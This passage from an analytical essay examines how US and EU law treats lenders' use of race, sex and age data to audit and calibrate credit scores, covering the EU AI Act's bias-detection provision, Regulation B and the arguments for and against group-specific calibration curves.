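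The lender may use group membership data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, document why it needs them, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They also delayed the duties for high-risk credit scoring, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The permission in Article 4a already applies, to give developers time to prepare, so a lender can audit its score by race before the Act requires it to manage bias. A separate proposal to add a broader exception for AI to the GDPR was still before the Council in June 2026.

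Article 4a covers "bias detection and correction", but it is doubtful that "correction" includes using a separate curve for each group. The lender would need every new applicant's race for as long as it used the curves, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data after the correction. Permission to process data also doesn't make it lawful to treat applicants unequally, and the race directive still applies.

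Lawyers disagree about whether a simple scorecard is an AI system under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that some traditional uses of logistic regression fall outside the definition. A lender whose scorecard falls outside it would not be subject to the Act's duties, but would also lose the Act's permission to use race data.

### Auditing, choosing a model and correcting a score

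The rules are clearer if we separate three ways a lender might use group data: to audit calibration by group, to use that audit to choose between models that ignore the group, and to apply a different calibration curve to each group's applicants.

| Use | US, race or sex | US, age | EU, sex | EU, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Allowed, usually with guessed race | Allowed | Allowed under ordinary data rules | Allowed only under strict conditions |
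| Model choice | Probably allowed, but disputed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, with the same limits on data |
| Separate curves | Forbidden | Allowed if people over 62 lose nothing | Almost certainly forbidden | Forbidden |

Audits are the least controversial use of group membership because they affect no applicant directly. Even so, during the consultation on the new Regulation B, several American lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep guessing applicants' race to test their own compliance. Legal audits don't necessarily measure calibration. According to Coots and colleagues, the most common regulatory measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. In the earlier three-score example, that ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, even though the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

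American lawyers disagree most about whether a lender may consider group membership when choosing between models. Suppose two models ignore sex and rank borrowers equally well, but one overstates women's default risk by two percentage points and the other by half a point. A lender who picks the second still gives a man and a woman with the same file the same score. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim argues that taking race into account while building a model is not always disparate treatment. The opposing view draws on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion test because they differed by race.

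Both sides can cite the new commentary to Regulation B. It does not prohibit neutral criteria unless they serve as proxies for a protected trait, "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on that trait. Choosing the more accurate of two models should therefore comply, but choosing a model in order to approve more Black applicants is harder to defend, especially if the lender's own files record that reason.

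Suppose a lender finds that its score understates Black applicants' risk, and that adding zip codes closes the gap. The model still doesn't use race as an input, but the zip codes improve calibration because they stand in for race. A lender that added them for that reason would have built the kind of proxy that even the narrower rule forbids. A lender that audits its score by race therefore can't safely adopt every model that passes the audit.

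In Europe, the law on indirect discrimination gives lenders a reason to choose the less harmful of two equally good models, because the more harmful one is then hard to justify as necessary. The main disagreement is about where direct discrimination begins. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that more algorithms discriminate directly than lawyers usually assume, including some that rely on close proxies. Both equality directives also allow member states to compensate for disadvantages linked to race or sex. Some corrections in a disadvantaged group's favour might qualify, but that clause is addressed to governments, so a private lender could not safely rely on it.

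### Should the law allow separate curves?

A score that ignores sex favors one sex if men and women with the same file repay at different rates. Suppose that at some score 8 percent of women and 10 percent of men default, and each default costs the lender $6,000. The expected loss is $480 on a loan to a woman and $600 on a loan to a man. With equal numbers of men and women, a common score puts the risk at 9 percent and the expected loss at $540, so each woman pays $60 towards men's defaults. Coots and colleagues found an error in this direction, and a separate curve for each sex would remove it.

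For race, the same correction would hurt the group that most people want fair lending law to protect. Suppose that, at the same score, 14 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants default, and one in five applicants is Black. A single curve for both groups gives a default risk of 10.8 percent and an expected loss to the lender of $648 per applicant. With separate curves, the expected loss rises to $840 for a Black applicant and falls to $600 for a white applicant.

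Supporters of separate curves can accept this result. Ignoring race hides the subsidy from the people who pay it, and a borrower approved on an understated risk can end up in default. If society wants to support Black borrowers, a public programme could do so openly without distorting anyone's predicted risk. American law already accepts the accuracy argument for using age. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that a criminal risk score could use sex because doing so made it more accurate.

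The main objection to a separate curve for each group is that it makes people pay for the defaults of others who share a trait they can't change. The correction would do the most harm to Black borrowers who will repay, who already have lower scores than white borrowers who will repay. If past discrimination left Black families with less savings, the correction would also charge them for the effects of that discrimination, and the higher interest could cause some of the predicted defaults.

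Recalibrating scores by race is also difficult in practice, because applicants who know that their race will lower their score have good reason not to state it. If a lender instead guessed race from surnames and addresses, it would charge some people more because of where they live, including white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods, which comes close to redlining.

One compromise would allow only corrections that help a disadvantaged group. That would end the overcharging of women and leave Black applicants' scores unchanged. But it would abandon group calibration as a general principle, because the score would stay wrong wherever correcting it would not help a disadvantaged group. Someone would also have to decide which groups count as disadvantaged, and the case of the Finnish applicant, a man from a sparsely populated area, shows how awkward that could be.

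The case for separate curves is stronger for sex than for race, but it is hard to write a law that allows one and forbids the other without giving up accuracy as the justification. It is much easier to defend letting lenders record race and sex for audits while keeping the answers from the people and software that make lending decisions. Mortgage lenders already collect this information, and extending the practice to cards and car loans would let auditors use recorded answers instead of guessing applicants' race and sex. A lender who found a calibration gap between groups could then collect better information about individual applicants instead of adjusting scores by group.
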